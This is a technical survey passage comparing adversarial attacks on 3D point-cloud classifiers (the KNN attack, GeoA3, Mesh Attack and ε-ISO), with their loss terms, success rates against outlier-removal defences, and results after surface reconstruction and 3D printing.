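Tsai and colleagues attacked two PointNet++ networks, one trained on 1,024-point clouds and the other on 2,048-point clouds. The 1,024-point network classified 89.6% of the ModelNet40 test set correctly. From the training and test data, they chose 20 objects in each of six classes, using only objects that the network classified correctly and whose surface their software could rebuild from the original points. They classified 16 random subsets of each adversarial cloud and averaged the results, so every percentage below comes from 320 classifications.

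| Original class | Untargeted | Target ranked second by the network | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Bottle | 100% | 97.5% | 16.3% |
| Car | 100% | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Chair | 99.7% | 93.1% | 72.2% |
| Monitor | 100% | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 81.6% |

These rates are for the network with 1,024 points. The attack can make the network mislabel almost any object, but it can't always produce the label the attacker chose. The average success rate for random targets is about 72%, and bottles lower it considerably. The attack nearly always got a bottle labelled as the class the network ranked second, but rarely as a class picked at random.

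Tsai and colleagues suggest that their limits on movement were too tight for the harder targets, and that the grouping and pooling in PointNet++ make it less sensitive to small changes. They expect looser limits to raise the success rate but make the changes easier for people to notice.

With only 20 objects per class, the exact percentages are not very reliable. On the network with 2,048 points, success with random targets rose from 72.2% to 87.2% for chairs and fell from 81.6% to 59.1% for sofas. Bottles were again by far the hardest to attack, at 13.4%, so their low rate is probably not just chance.

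Xiang and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate with targeted attacks, but under easier conditions. They attacked PointNet, kept the same points throughout, and chose their targets from ten classes instead of 38.

### Success after outlier removal

Tsai and colleagues wanted to make real objects, so they tested SOR on points taken from a mesh rather than on the adversarial clouds directly. They built the mesh through the changed points and took the points on it closest to those changed points. They then tried 30 versions of SOR, with $k$ from 2 to 10 and a cut-off between 0 and 1 standard deviations above the mean. A cut-off of 0 is very strict because it deletes every point whose average distance to its neighbours is above the mean for the cloud.

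| Attack | Without SOR | $k$ = 2, cut-off at 1 | $k$ = 10, cut-off at 0 | Range over all 30 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 95.3% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 98.4–99.9% |
| Target ranked second | 92.1% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 82.5–96.0% |
| Random target | 60.8% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.1–68.5% |

Wen and colleagues found that SOR almost completely defeated the point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues, although their test used a different network and a different rule for how many points to delete. SOR usually made the KNN attack more successful. It raised untargeted success in all 30 settings and success with random targets in 22. Only strict versions with a larger $k$ reduced the random-target rate.

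The paper doesn't explain the increase. In the untargeted case, some of the increase may come from ordinary classification mistakes, because deleting points also makes the network less accurate on clean clouds. Tsai and colleagues stopped at $k$ = 10 because, according to Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on clean clouds would otherwise drop below 80%. Ordinary mistakes are a less likely explanation for random targets, since they would seldom produce the one label the attacker wanted.

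It is also unclear how much of the resistance to SOR comes from the kNN term. Tsai and colleagues credit the random subsets as well, but they don't test either one without the other.

### The version that later papers use

Most later papers compare their methods with a simpler attack. Wu and colleagues rewrote the KNN attack in PyTorch to test their defence. They kept the Chamfer and kNN distances, the clipping and the projection, and ran 2,500 optimisation steps, as they say the original did. But they started from 1,024 points per object and describe no random subsets. They also left out the mesh and gave the changed points straight to the defence and the classifier. They assigned each object in the ModelNet40 test set a random wrong label as its target.

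The Ecosyste.ms index entry for the *IF-Defense* code lists the KNN attack alongside ready-made versions of the attacks that move, add or drop points, so other researchers can easily include all four in a comparison.

Later papers describe the attack more briefly. *APC* (2026), which proposes another defence, describes the KNN attack as a point-moving attack with an additional kNN distance constraint, run for 2,500 steps. It mentions neither the inward-move rule nor the random subsets. In *KNN-Defense*, Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues (2025) call the attack "Shift-KNN" and run it on 2,250 object-target pairs, following the procedure of Xiang and colleagues. Their defence finds the training objects most similar to the input and combines the network's predictions for them, which is unrelated to the attack's kNN term despite the similar name.

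A "KNN" result in a recent paper may therefore be poor evidence about the method of Tsai and colleagues. If the attacker optimises one fixed set of 1,024 points, the wrong label can again depend on particular points, and deleting a few of them may restore the correct label. This could partly explain why Wu and colleagues found SOR much more effective against their version.

The limit on how far points can move also varies. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) tests the attack with limits of 0.18 and 0.45, and reports success rates of 99.6% to 100% on the networks it was optimised against.

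The simplified attack is still harder to undo by denoising than plain point-moving. In a test reported in *APC*, a denoising network called PD-LTS processed adversarial clouds from ModelNet40 before PointNet classified them. PointNet then correctly classified 83.9% of the clouds from a point-moving attack with an L2 penalty, but only 7.3% of those from the KNN attack, which apparently leaves little that resembles noise for PD-LTS to remove.

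Some researchers also use the kNN distance to measure how noticeable an attack is. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) reports it alongside curvature and three other measures, and includes the KNN attack in its comparison. A low score is only weak evidence that the KNN attack is hard to notice, because the attack directly minimises this distance.

### Even spacing on a rugged surface

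The kNN term depends only on the changed cloud, so its value is the same whether a bump was in the original object or the attack added it. The Chamfer term compares the changed cloud with the original, but it can give a smooth swelling and a rough surface the same value.

The earlier example shows how much roughness the kNN term allows. In it, a point on a flat table top has neighbours that all lie 0.04 away, and the threshold is 0.00226. If the point rises by 0.025 while its neighbours stay put, its kNN distance becomes 0.04² + 0.025², or about 0.0022, still below the threshold. The surface around it now slopes at more than 30 degrees. Many points could rise like this, with flat patches between them, and the term would still be zero.

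The threshold also depends on the cloud, so a point counts as stray only in comparison with the other points. If the whole surface becomes evenly rougher, the average kNN distance and the threshold rise together, and the attack does not penalise the roughness. SOR misses this roughness too, because it also takes its cut-off from the cloud.

Points can also reduce their kNN distances by sliding along the surface into clusters. In the clouds they attacked, Wu and colleagues found that the kNN constraint led most points to move along the surface, which changed their spacing considerably. Movement off the surface was a lesser effect. Clusters leave the shape of the object intact, but networks such as DGCNN, which compute features from nearby points, are sensitive to them.

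The KNN attack controls the distances between points, but only loosely controls the surface they describe. Its objective doesn't compare the slope and curvature at a point with those at the same place on the original object.

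## How does GeoA3 preserve the shape of the surface?

Unlike the KNN attack, GeoA3 compares the surface around each changed point with the surface at the same place on the original object. Wen and colleagues argue that people will overlook a change if it leaves the surface about as smooth as before. The attack therefore penalises both distance from the original cloud and changes in local curvature, which is how sharply the surface bends at a point.

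Within the Carlini-Wagner framework, GeoA3 minimises

$$f(P') + \beta\,\big(D_C(P',P) + 0.1\,D_H(P',P) + D_\kappa(P',P)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the misclassification loss, $D_C$ is the two-way Chamfer distance, $D_H$ is the one-way squared Hausdorff distance, and $D_\kappa$ is the new curvature term. The weights inside the brackets are fixed, and a binary search adjusts $\beta$, which has the same role as $\lambda$ in Xiang and colleagues' attack.

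### Finding the normal

A point cloud doesn't record which way the surface faces, so GeoA3 estimates this from nearby points. For each original point $p$, it takes the 16 nearest neighbours $q$ and builds a 3 × 3 covariance matrix:

$$M_p = \sum_{q \in N_p} (q-p)(q-p)^\top$$

For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top M_p\, v$ is the sum of the neighbours' squared offsets from $p$ along $v$. On a smooth surface, the neighbours spread out along the surface and very little perpendicular to it. The direction with the smallest sum is therefore a good estimate of the normal, and it is the eigenvector of $M_p$ with the smallest eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors span the tangent plane.

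For example, suppose $p$ lies on a flat, horizontal patch and its 16 neighbours are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.05 around it. The squared offsets add up to 0.02 along each horizontal axis and to 0 along the vertical axis, so the normal is vertical. The calculation doesn't determine whether the normal points up or down. The KNN attack needs that direction for its rule against inward moves, but GeoA3 doesn't.

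### Estimating the curvature

GeoA3 estimates the curvature at $p$ from the angles between the normal $n_p$ and the directions to the $k$ neighbours:

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N_p} \left| \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p \rVert_2} \cdot n_p \right|$$

Each term is the absolute cosine of one of these angles. A neighbour in the tangent plane contributes 0 because its direction from $p$ is at a right angle to the normal, while a neighbour directly above or below $p$ contributes 1. A flat patch therefore has $\kappa = 0$. Because the values are absolute, neighbours above and below the plane don't cancel each other out, and the sign of the normal doesn't matter.

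On a sphere of radius $r$, a neighbour at distance $d$ contributes exactly $d/(2r)$. With neighbours 0.1 away, $\kappa$ is 0.05 on a sphere of radius 1 and 0.1 on a sphere of radius 0.5, which bends twice as sharply. But $\kappa$ also depends on the neighbours' distance, so the same sphere gets a lower value when more points cover it. When Wen and colleagues tested clouds of 2,048 and 4,096 points, they raised $k$ to 32 and 64, which keeps each neighbourhood about the same size.

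The curvature term compares each changed point $p'$ with the nearest original point $p$:

$$D_\kappa(P',P) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p' \in P'} \big(\kappa'(p') - \kappa(p)\big)^2$$

GeoA3 penalises only the change in $\kappa$. Some networks that reconstruct surfaces from images use a similar formula but minimise $\kappa$ itself, which favours flat surfaces. In GeoA3, rounding off the right-angled edge of a table top, where $\kappa$ is about 0.45, would raise the penalty just as adding a bump would.

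### Why reusing the original normals matters

To calculate $\kappa'$, GeoA3 finds the 16 nearest neighbours in the changed cloud but takes the normal from the nearest original point. Wen and colleagues do this for speed, since they can calculate all the normals once and look them up later.

GeoA3's curvature term also penalises tilting. If a flat patch tilts by 10 degrees and stays flat, its curvature doesn't change, but $\kappa'$ rises from 0 to about 0.11 because the patch is no longer at right angles to the old normal. The term therefore helps preserve the slope of the surface as well as its curvature.

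Second, a point that moves far can't distort its own normal. If the point in the flat-patch example rises by more than 0.035, its neighbours' vertical offsets become larger overall than their offsets along either horizontal axis. A recalculated normal would then lie along the patch instead of pointing out of it.

### What it costs to lift one point

Suppose the flat patch belongs to a cloud of 1,024 points, and one point rises by 0.02 while its neighbours stay in place. The distance to each neighbour grows from 0.05 to 0.054, and the cosine for each is 0.02 / 0.054, or 0.37. The point's $\kappa$ therefore rises from 0 to 0.37.

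Squaring 0.37 and dividing by 1,024 gives about 0.000135. The neighbours add a little more because each now has one neighbour outside its tangent plane, bringing the curvature term to 0.00014. The squared Hausdorff distance is 0.0004, or 0.00004 after weighting. The Chamfer distance is less than 0.000001.

The table compares this with three other changes, assuming the whole cloud is a flat sheet with the same spacing. In the last row, about half of each point's neighbours move in the opposite direction to the point.

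| Change | Chamfer term | Weighted Hausdorff term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point rises by 0.02 | 0.0000008 | 0.00004 | 0.00014 |
| One point slides sideways by 0.02 | 0.0000008 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Every point rises by 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Every point moves up or down by 0.01 at random | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | about 0.035 |

Only the curvature term distinguishes the smooth shift in the third row from the roughness in the fourth. Raising the whole sheet by 0.01 also incurs only a slightly higher total penalty than lifting a single point by 0.02. This pushes the attack towards moving neighbouring points together.

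The curvature term is less effective against tall spikes. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1, a single point on a flat patch adds at most about 0.001 to the term through its own $\kappa$, however far it moves. A point that rises by 0.3 already adds 0.00095, so doubling its height adds almost nothing. The weighted Hausdorff term for the same spike is 0.009, and it quadruples when the height doubles.

The Hausdorff term has a different weakness, because it depends only on the farthest point. Once one point has risen by 0.02, nine more can rise by the same amount without increasing the Hausdorff term. The curvature term would grow about tenfold if the ten points were well separated.

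The balance between the two terms also depends on the spacing of the points. For a small lift, the curvature term is larger than the weighted Hausdorff term only if the neighbours are within about 0.1. If 1,024 random points cover a sphere of radius 1, a point's 16 nearest neighbours are about 0.17 away on average, and the curvature term for one small lift is about a third of the Hausdorff term.

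### A loss that keeps pushing

GeoA3 replaces Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with cross-entropy. For a target label $t$ and logits $Z$, the loss is

$$f(P') = -\log \frac{\exp(Z(P')_t)}{\sum_i \exp(Z(P')_i)}$$

In the earlier example of a chair with logits of 8 for "chair", 5 for "table" (the target) and 3 for "sofa", cross-entropy is 3.05, almost the same as the margin loss of 3. The two losses differ once the attack begins to succeed. If the logit for "table" rises to 8, the margin loss is zero, but cross-entropy is still 0.70, and it falls to 0.007 only when the logit for "table" is 5 higher than the logit for "chair".

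GeoA3 moves the cloud further than is needed to change the label, so the wrong label is more likely to remain if a defence deletes some points. The lead of 15 in the KNN attack serves a similar purpose. Wen and colleagues note that cross-entropy would produce clearly visible changes without the geometric penalties.

The binary search starts with $\beta$ at 2,500. At that value, lifting one point by 0.02 adds 0.46 to the objective, and raising the whole sheet by 0.01 adds 0.53. Moving every point up or down by 0.01 at random adds almost 90, far more than reducing a loss of 3.05 to zero would subtract.

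The search runs ten rounds of 500 steps each. That makes 5,000 steps for each object and target, twice as many as in the simplified KNN attack. The steps use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9.

Wen and colleagues also tried fixed values of $\beta$, and GeoA3's success rate varied less with $\beta$ than that of Xiang and colleagues' attack. Wen and colleagues attribute this to GeoA3 constraining the cloud as a whole instead of each point. This explanation is doubtful, because GeoA3's Hausdorff term limits the farthest point, while the formula Xiang and colleagues give limits only the total movement.

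The geometric penalties also work when the goal is to make objects easier to classify. In an earlier version of the paper, *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial and Cooperative Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) did this by replacing the target label with the correct one. New networks trained and tested on the adjusted clouds were more accurate. However, the adjustments to the test objects also used their correct labels, so this doesn't show that the networks would be more accurate on unlabelled objects.

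### Geometric regularity

To measure how smooth an attacked cloud is, Wen and colleagues define its geometric regularity, $R$:

$$R(P) = \max_{p \in P} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N_p} \lVert q - \text{proj}(q) \rVert_2$$

Here $\text{proj}(q)$ is the nearest position to $q$ on the tangent plane at $p$. For each point, the formula averages the distances from its neighbours to this plane, and $R$ is the largest of these averages. A lower $R$ means the roughest neighbourhood in the cloud is smoother. When one point rises 0.02 above the flat patch, all its neighbours lie 0.02 below its tangent plane, so $R$ is 0.02.

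$R$ is computed from a single cloud, whereas $D_\kappa$ compares the attacked cloud with the original. Sharp edges therefore raise $R$ even on an untouched object, and because $R$ is a maximum, it doesn't show whether the rest of the surface is smooth or rough. The paper's main tables list $R$ only for attacked clouds, so they don't show how much of the roughness was there before the attack.

$R$ can also understate the height of a spike, because it uses tangent planes calculated from the attacked cloud. If a point rises 0.3 above the flat patch, the plane that best fits its neighbours stands upright and runs through the spike. The neighbours are about 0.03 from this plane on average, so $R$ is only slightly larger than for a spike 0.02 high.

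GeoA3 does less well on another measure of curvature. In *Topo-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) measure how much an attack changes the standard deviation of curvature in a cloud. For attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 objects, they report a change of 1.71 for GeoA3 and 0.95 for the attack of Xiang and colleagues, which has no curvature term. On DGCNN the changes were almost equal, at 1.03 and 1.02. This measure can miss some distortion, because curvature can move from one part of an object to another without changing the standard deviation. Still, a low $R$ is not enough to show that GeoA3 preserves curvature across the whole surface.

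### Which term does the work?

Wen and colleagues removed one geometric term at a time and attacked PointNet with 25 objects from each of ten classes. Every version reached 100% targeted success without a defence. They then used statistical outlier removal (SOR) to delete a fixed share of the points, starting with the most isolated. The last row keeps all three terms but uses the margin loss.

| Version of GeoA3 | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | $R$ |
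|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 83.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 11.7% | 0.097 |
| No Chamfer term | 82.2% | 50.1% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 0.102 |
| No Hausdorff term | 24.5% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 0.159 |
| No curvature term | 53.9% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 0.106 |
| All three terms, margin loss | 78.6% | 45.0% | 21.2% | 4.4% | 0.082 |

The Hausdorff term matters most when SOR deletes only a few points. Without the Hausdorff term, deleting about ten points per cloud stops three quarters of the attacks, which suggests that most of them relied on a few outliers. The flat-patch example helps explain why the curvature term couldn't prevent these outliers, since its penalty levels off as a spike grows taller.

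The curvature term becomes more important as SOR deletes more points. With 10% removed, leaving out the curvature term lowers the success rate slightly more than leaving out the Hausdorff term. Wen and colleagues explain that the curvature term spreads the change more evenly over the cloud. This fits the calculation for ten lifted points, where the curvature term penalises every bump but the Hausdorff term depends only on the tallest.

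The Chamfer term makes little difference. With 1% of the points removed, leaving out the term lowers the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 30 of 2,250 attacks, which could be chance. But the test may understate the term's value, because only the Chamfer term grows as more of a surface shifts smoothly in the same direction, and neither SOR nor $R$ is designed to detect such a shift.

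Surprisingly, removing the curvature term raises $R$, the paper's own measure of smoothness, by only 9%, while removing the Hausdorff term raises it by 64%. The choice of loss also matters more than the curvature term, since switching to the margin loss lowers $R$ by 15%. The term designed to preserve curvature therefore contributes relatively little by this measure, partly because $R$ reflects only the roughest neighbourhood, which is often where an outlier lies.

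Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy makes GeoA3 harder to defend against but leaves the surface rougher. The success rate after 10% removal rises from 21.2% to 31.6%, and $R$ rises from 0.082 to 0.097. The margin loss in this comparison required no lead, so the experiment doesn't show whether a moderate lead would give a better compromise. When Wen and colleagues used cross-entropy in Xiang and colleagues' attack, its $R$ rose from 0.177 to 0.196 and SOR still defeated it almost completely. Cross-entropy therefore seems to help much only when combined with the geometric penalties.

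These experiments don't show how much of GeoA3's performance a simpler attack could match, because no version uses the Hausdorff term alone. The binary search also picks a new $\beta$ for each version, so removing one term can change how strongly the others act.

Topo-ADV gives some indirect evidence about the Hausdorff term. Nampoothiry and colleagues use a curvature penalty of the same form as GeoA3's and also penalise Chamfer distance, changes in the normals and uneven movement, but not Hausdorff distance. Instead, they cap each point's shift at 0.55 and remove movement along the normal. On ModelNet40 they report a Hausdorff distance of 0.23 and a Chamfer distance of 0.0024. If neither figure is squared, at least one point ended up far from the original cloud even though most points hardly moved. The attack differs from GeoA3 in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of leaving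 out the Hausdorff penalty.

Wen and colleagues found fairly stable results when they used more points. With 1% of points removed, the attack's success rate was 83.5% for clouds of 1,024 points, 81.0% for 2,048 and 80.8% for 4,096. With 10% removed, it fell from 31.6% for the smallest clouds to 22.3% for the largest.

### Changes that the penalties miss

Zhang, Gu and colleagues argue in *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds* that GeoA3 ignores the direction of a distortion because it averages over all neighbours. They argue that direction affects what people notice. Moving a point on a cylinder parallel to the axis keeps the shape the same, but moving it in the direction in which the surface bends can change the shape considerably.

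The average can also stay nearly the same when the shape changes. A patch on a cylinder of radius 0.2 bends in one direction and is straight along the axis, while a patch on a sphere of radius 0.4 bends in every direction, half as sharply as the cylinder does in its one. If the neighbours are equally far away and evenly spread, both patches have nearly the same $\kappa$.

Because of the absolute value, $\kappa$ can also stay the same when a bulge becomes a dent. On a sphere of radius 1, a point's neighbours 0.1 away lie 0.005 below its tangent plane. If the point moves inwards by 0.01, the neighbours lie 0.005 above its tangent plane, and $\kappa$ is unchanged. A dent this shallow would be hard to see, but the dent could be deeper on surfaces that bend more sharply or with neighbours farther apart.

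Zhang and colleagues also criticise attacks that combine several penalties because finding suitable weights takes time. GeoA3's results only partly support this criticism. When Wen and colleagues varied the Hausdorff and curvature weights one at a time, success after 5% removal stayed fairly stable, and their default weights gave the best $R$. They ran this test only on PointNet, so other networks might need different weights.

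GeoA3 does less to limit movement along the surface. If a point slides across a flat patch, its neighbours stay in its tangent plane and $\kappa$ remains 0. The Hausdorff term restrains a short slide, but not a longer one that ends near another original point. If a point slides 0.05 and lands exactly on its neighbour, the Hausdorff distance returns to zero. Only the Chamfer term penalises the gap left behind, and it adds just 0.0000024.

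An attack can therefore bunch points together in some places and leave gaps in others with very little penalty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the changed points may describe a deformed surface, a different sample of the original surface, or a mixture of the two. A defender could undo the effect of a different sample by drawing new points from the surface. Wen's team therefore developed a variant of GeoA3 that penalises uneven spacing and projects each point's movement onto the surface normal, so that the attack has to change the surface itself.

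## Do the attacks survive resampling and 3D printing?

To fool a network with a real object, an attacker has to build a closed surface through the attacked points, print it and wait for a scanner to record it. The scanner records its own points, so the network never receives the ones the attack optimised. Wen and colleagues mention that the attacked cloud could instead guide a LiDAR spoofer, a device that feeds false points to a laser scanner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, object that this is hard on a real road because the device has to be aimed at the scanner.

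Whether the wrong label survives a new scan depends on what the attack changed. If it raises 20 neighbouring points on a flat patch by 0.03, the surface now has a bump, which new points drawn from it will also show. If it slides the 20 points sideways into a tight cluster, the surface stays flat, and new points drawn at random from it won't form the same cluster. The network then receives an ordinary sample of the original object, which is the kind of input it learned to classify. A single tall spike is also fragile, because it covers so little area that few new points land on it, and the software that builds the surface may smooth it away.

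This makes it hard for an attack to be both unnoticeable and durable. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024), people notice points that leave the surface more than points that move but stay on it, so its attack pulls moved points back onto the surface. The closer the points end up to the surface, the less the surface itself changes, and the more of the attack resampling should undo. Liu and colleagues' projection onto the mesh has the same weakness.

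### The KNN attack on a rebuilt surface

Tsai and colleagues measured how much of the KNN attack survives each step. They built a mesh with Screened Poisson Surface Reconstruction, an algorithm that fits a closed surface to points with known normals. The attack had moved the points, so they gave each one the average normal of its nearest original points. They also deleted loose pieces of mesh with fewer than 1,024 faces.

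They then took two sets of 10,000 points from each mesh, one with the points on the mesh closest to the attacked points and the other chosen at random. The table gives the average success rate over their six classes for PointNet++ with 1,024 input points.

| Points given to the network | Untargeted | Target ranked second | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked points | 99.9% | 97.2% | 71.7% |
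| Mesh points nearest to the attacked points | 95.3% | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| Random mesh points | 50.2% | 46.8% | 6.8% |

The last two rows use the same meshes, so the difference between them comes entirely from where the points lie on the surface. For random targets, building the mesh lowers the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points, and spreading the points out lowers it by another 54. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on points in particular regions or on uneven spacing. That fits Wu and colleagues' observation that the KNN attack mostly moves points along the surface.

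Optimising on a new random subset at every step doesn't protect the attack from this, because every subset comes from the same 10,000 moved points. A region that is crowded in the full cloud is crowded in almost every subset.

Success rates differed widely between classes. With random mesh points, untargeted attacks succeeded on 92.5% of bottles and 89.4% of airplanes, but on only 18.1% of cars and 15.6% of monitors. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, but Tsai and colleagues don't report how often the network mislabels unattacked objects after the same treatment. Such mistakes matter less for attacks with random targets, which succeeded on 27.8% of airplanes and fewer than 8% of objects in every other class, with no successes on bottles. The network with 2,048 input points was harder to fool, with average success rates of 30.8% for untargeted attacks and 1.9% for random targets.

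Tsai and colleagues also printed ten attacked objects, scanned them and drew 50,000 points from each scan. Seven of the ten still fooled PointNet++. Most of the failures were complex objects, for which the scanner lost many points. The scanner also couldn't properly capture the inner surfaces of bowls and cups.

The seven out of ten isn't comparable with the 6.8% for random targets. Tsai and colleagues don't say how they chose the ten objects, and Zhang and colleagues later wrote that the objects came from meshes that had already fooled the network. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a fair one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

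### How the extended GeoA3 changes the surface

The extended GeoA3 adds a penalty on uneven point spacing, which Wen and colleagues adapted from PU-GAN, a network that adds points to sparse clouds. It also adds iterative normal projection, which removes the points' sideways movement after every step.

The penalty, or uniformity term, draws a small ball of radius $r$ around each of the $n$ points and counts the points inside it, $m_i$. If the whole cloud fits in a ball of radius $R$, the expected count is $\bar m = n r^2 / R^2$, because the area of a surface grows with the square of the radius. The term is

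$$D_U = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i u_i\, g_i$$

The factor $u_i$ depends on how many points the ball holds, and $g_i$ on how evenly they are spaced:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_j \frac{(d_{ij} - \bar d_i)^2}{\bar d_i} \qquad u_i = \frac{(m_i - \bar m)^2}{\bar m} \qquad \bar d_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{3}\, m_i}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from point $j$ in the ball to its closest neighbour there. The target distance $\bar d_i$ is the spacing between adjacent points when $m_i$ points form a regular triangular pattern on a disc of radius $r$.

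For example, with 10,000 points, $R = 1$ and $r = 0.05$, each ball should hold 25 points. $u_i$ is 4 for a ball with either 35 or 15 points. The factor $g_i$ measures how far the gaps in the ball are from the regular gap, which is 0.016 for a ball with 35 points.

The count is a whole number, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. In effect, $u_i$ is a weight that makes the attack even out the spacing more strongly in crowded and sparse areas. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a ball with exactly 25 points adds nothing, however unevenly they are spaced.

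Iterative normal projection starts each round with an ordinary gradient step. For each moved point $\tilde p$, it finds the nearest original point $p$ and the shift between them, $\Delta = \tilde p - p$. It then keeps only the part of the shift along $n_p$, the unit normal at $p$:

$$p' = p + (\Delta \cdot n_p)\, n_p$$

The next round starts from the projected point $p'$. Suppose a point starts at (0, 0, 0) with a vertical normal, and the gradient step moves it to (0.01, 0, 0.02). The projection puts it at (0, 0, 0.02). If the next step adds (0.01, 0, 0.01), the projection puts it at (0, 0, 0.03). The point's height builds up over the rounds, while the projection removes its sideways movement each time. Liu and colleagues' projection keeps the sideways movement and removes the movement along the normal.

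The projection alone can't prevent clusters. If 10,000 random points cover a sphere of radius 1, each is on average about 0.018 from its nearest neighbour. With GeoA3's learning rate of 0.01, one sideways step can therefore bring a point closer to its neighbour's original position than to its own. The projection then places the point on the neighbour's normal, leaving a gap that the uniformity term has to correct.

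### How much of GeoA3 survives

Wen and colleagues tested the extended attack on every test object that each network classified correctly, with 10,000 points per object and random targets. They rebuilt each surface with Points2Surf, a neural network that infers a surface from points, and drew new points from it. They tested the KNN attack the same way.

| Network | KNN attack, success | Extended GeoA3, success | KNN attack, $R$ | Extended GeoA3, $R$ |
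|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.8% | 19.7% | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| PointNet++ | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| DGCNN | 4.2% | 8.2% | 0.123 | 0.115 |

The KNN attack's 6.2% rate on PointNet++ is close to the 6.8% in Tsai and colleagues' own test, although the two groups used different objects and software to rebuild the surfaces. The low rate is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular reconstruction method.

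The extended GeoA3 does better on every network, but at least four out of five attacks still fail. Wen and colleagues call it only a small step towards attacks on surfaces. They didn't test the original GeoA3 this way, or either addition on its own, so it isn't clear which part of the method produces the improvement.

They then printed 15 objects in resin and scanned them, and 11 (73%) still fooled PointNet. All 15 came from attacks that had already survived meshing and resampling, so the 73% applies only to such attacks. If the 15 were typical of the 19.7% that succeeded on PointNet, about 14% of all attacked objects would still fool it after printing. They don't report how they chose the 15, and the true figure could be lower if they picked the most promising successes.

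### Mesh Attack

Zhang and colleagues noticed that changes too small to see in a point cloud can produce a very rough surface when software builds a mesh from it. This roughness makes the attack much less effective and the object hard to print. Their method, Mesh Attack, avoids building a mesh from points by starting with a mesh and moving its vertices, the corners of its triangles.

The network still needs points, so the attack samples them from the triangles. A point $p$ inside a triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is a weighted average of the corners:

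$$p = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \lambda_3 v_3 \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1$$

If a sampled point $p$ has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the corners of its triangle, raising the first corner $v_1$ by 0.1 raises $p$ by 0.05. This relation lets the attack convert the gradient for each point into a gradient for the three corners. A sampled point can't leave its triangle, so the attack can't create a stray point without moving part of the surface.

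Mesh Attack uses cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner framework, with three penalties. A Chamfer term keeps the new surface near the original, and a Laplacian term pulls each vertex towards the centre of its neighbours. The third is called an edge length loss, but its formula depends on the angle $\theta$ between two triangles that share an edge:

$$\sum (\cos\theta + 1)^2$$

This is zero for a flat join, where $\theta$ is 180 degrees, and 1 for a right angle. It discourages sharp folds, including those in the original object. No vertex may move by more than 0.1.

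With random targets, Mesh Attack succeeded 90.2% of the time on PointNet, 98.0% on PointNet++ and 59.4% on DGCNN. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with the rates Wen and colleagues published for the KNN attack and GeoA3, without rerunning either attack. They also trained their own networks and used Manifold40, a version of ModelNet40 in which every mesh is closed. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since Mesh Attack skips the step that damages the other two attacks.

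The attack needs quite large vertex movements. In a test on PointNet with 8,000-face meshes, the success rate depended heavily on how far each vertex could move.

| Largest movement allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.5% |
| 0.04 | 23.8% |
| 0.06 | 54.4% |
| 0.08 | 74.1% |
| 0.10 | 85.4% |

By comparison, Xiang and colleagues' attack moved most points by less than 0.005 and reached a 100% success rate. Fooling PointNet by changing the shape seems to take much more movement than fooling it with a few well-chosen points.

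The rate also depends on the mesh. It was 85.4% on closed meshes but 57.2% on the original ModelNet40 meshes, many of which have gaps or faulty joins. It was 96.3% with 2,000 faces and 46.7% with 32,000. An attacker who has only a scan would have to build a suitable mesh first, but this reconstruction comes before the attack, so it can't damage the adversarial changes.

Zhang and colleagues also printed and scanned 15 objects, again chosen from successful attacks, and 12 still fooled PointNet, compared with 11 out of 15 for GeoA3. Printing and scanning therefore seem to affect the two attacks about equally, and most of Mesh Attack's advantage comes from the earlier steps. Multiplying the rates as before gives a success rate across all attacked objects of about 72% for Mesh Attack and about 14% for GeoA3.

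### Near-isometric deformation

*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reported that Mesh Attack often leaves visible distortions and surfaces that pass through themselves, which can make an object impossible to print. The paper's own attack, ε-ISO, also moves mesh vertices but is designed to bend the surface without stretching it.

A deformation is isometric if it preserves the length of every curve drawn on the surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is isometric, but stretching a sheet of rubber isn't. Miao and colleagues call two surfaces ε-isometric if there is a constant $n$ such that no length changes by more than a fraction $n\varepsilon$. Checking every curve would be impractical, so the attack penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, which is the product of a surface's largest and smallest curvature at a point. On a mesh,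 it follows from the angles $\theta_i$ that meet at a vertex $v$:

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i(v)}{A(v)}$$

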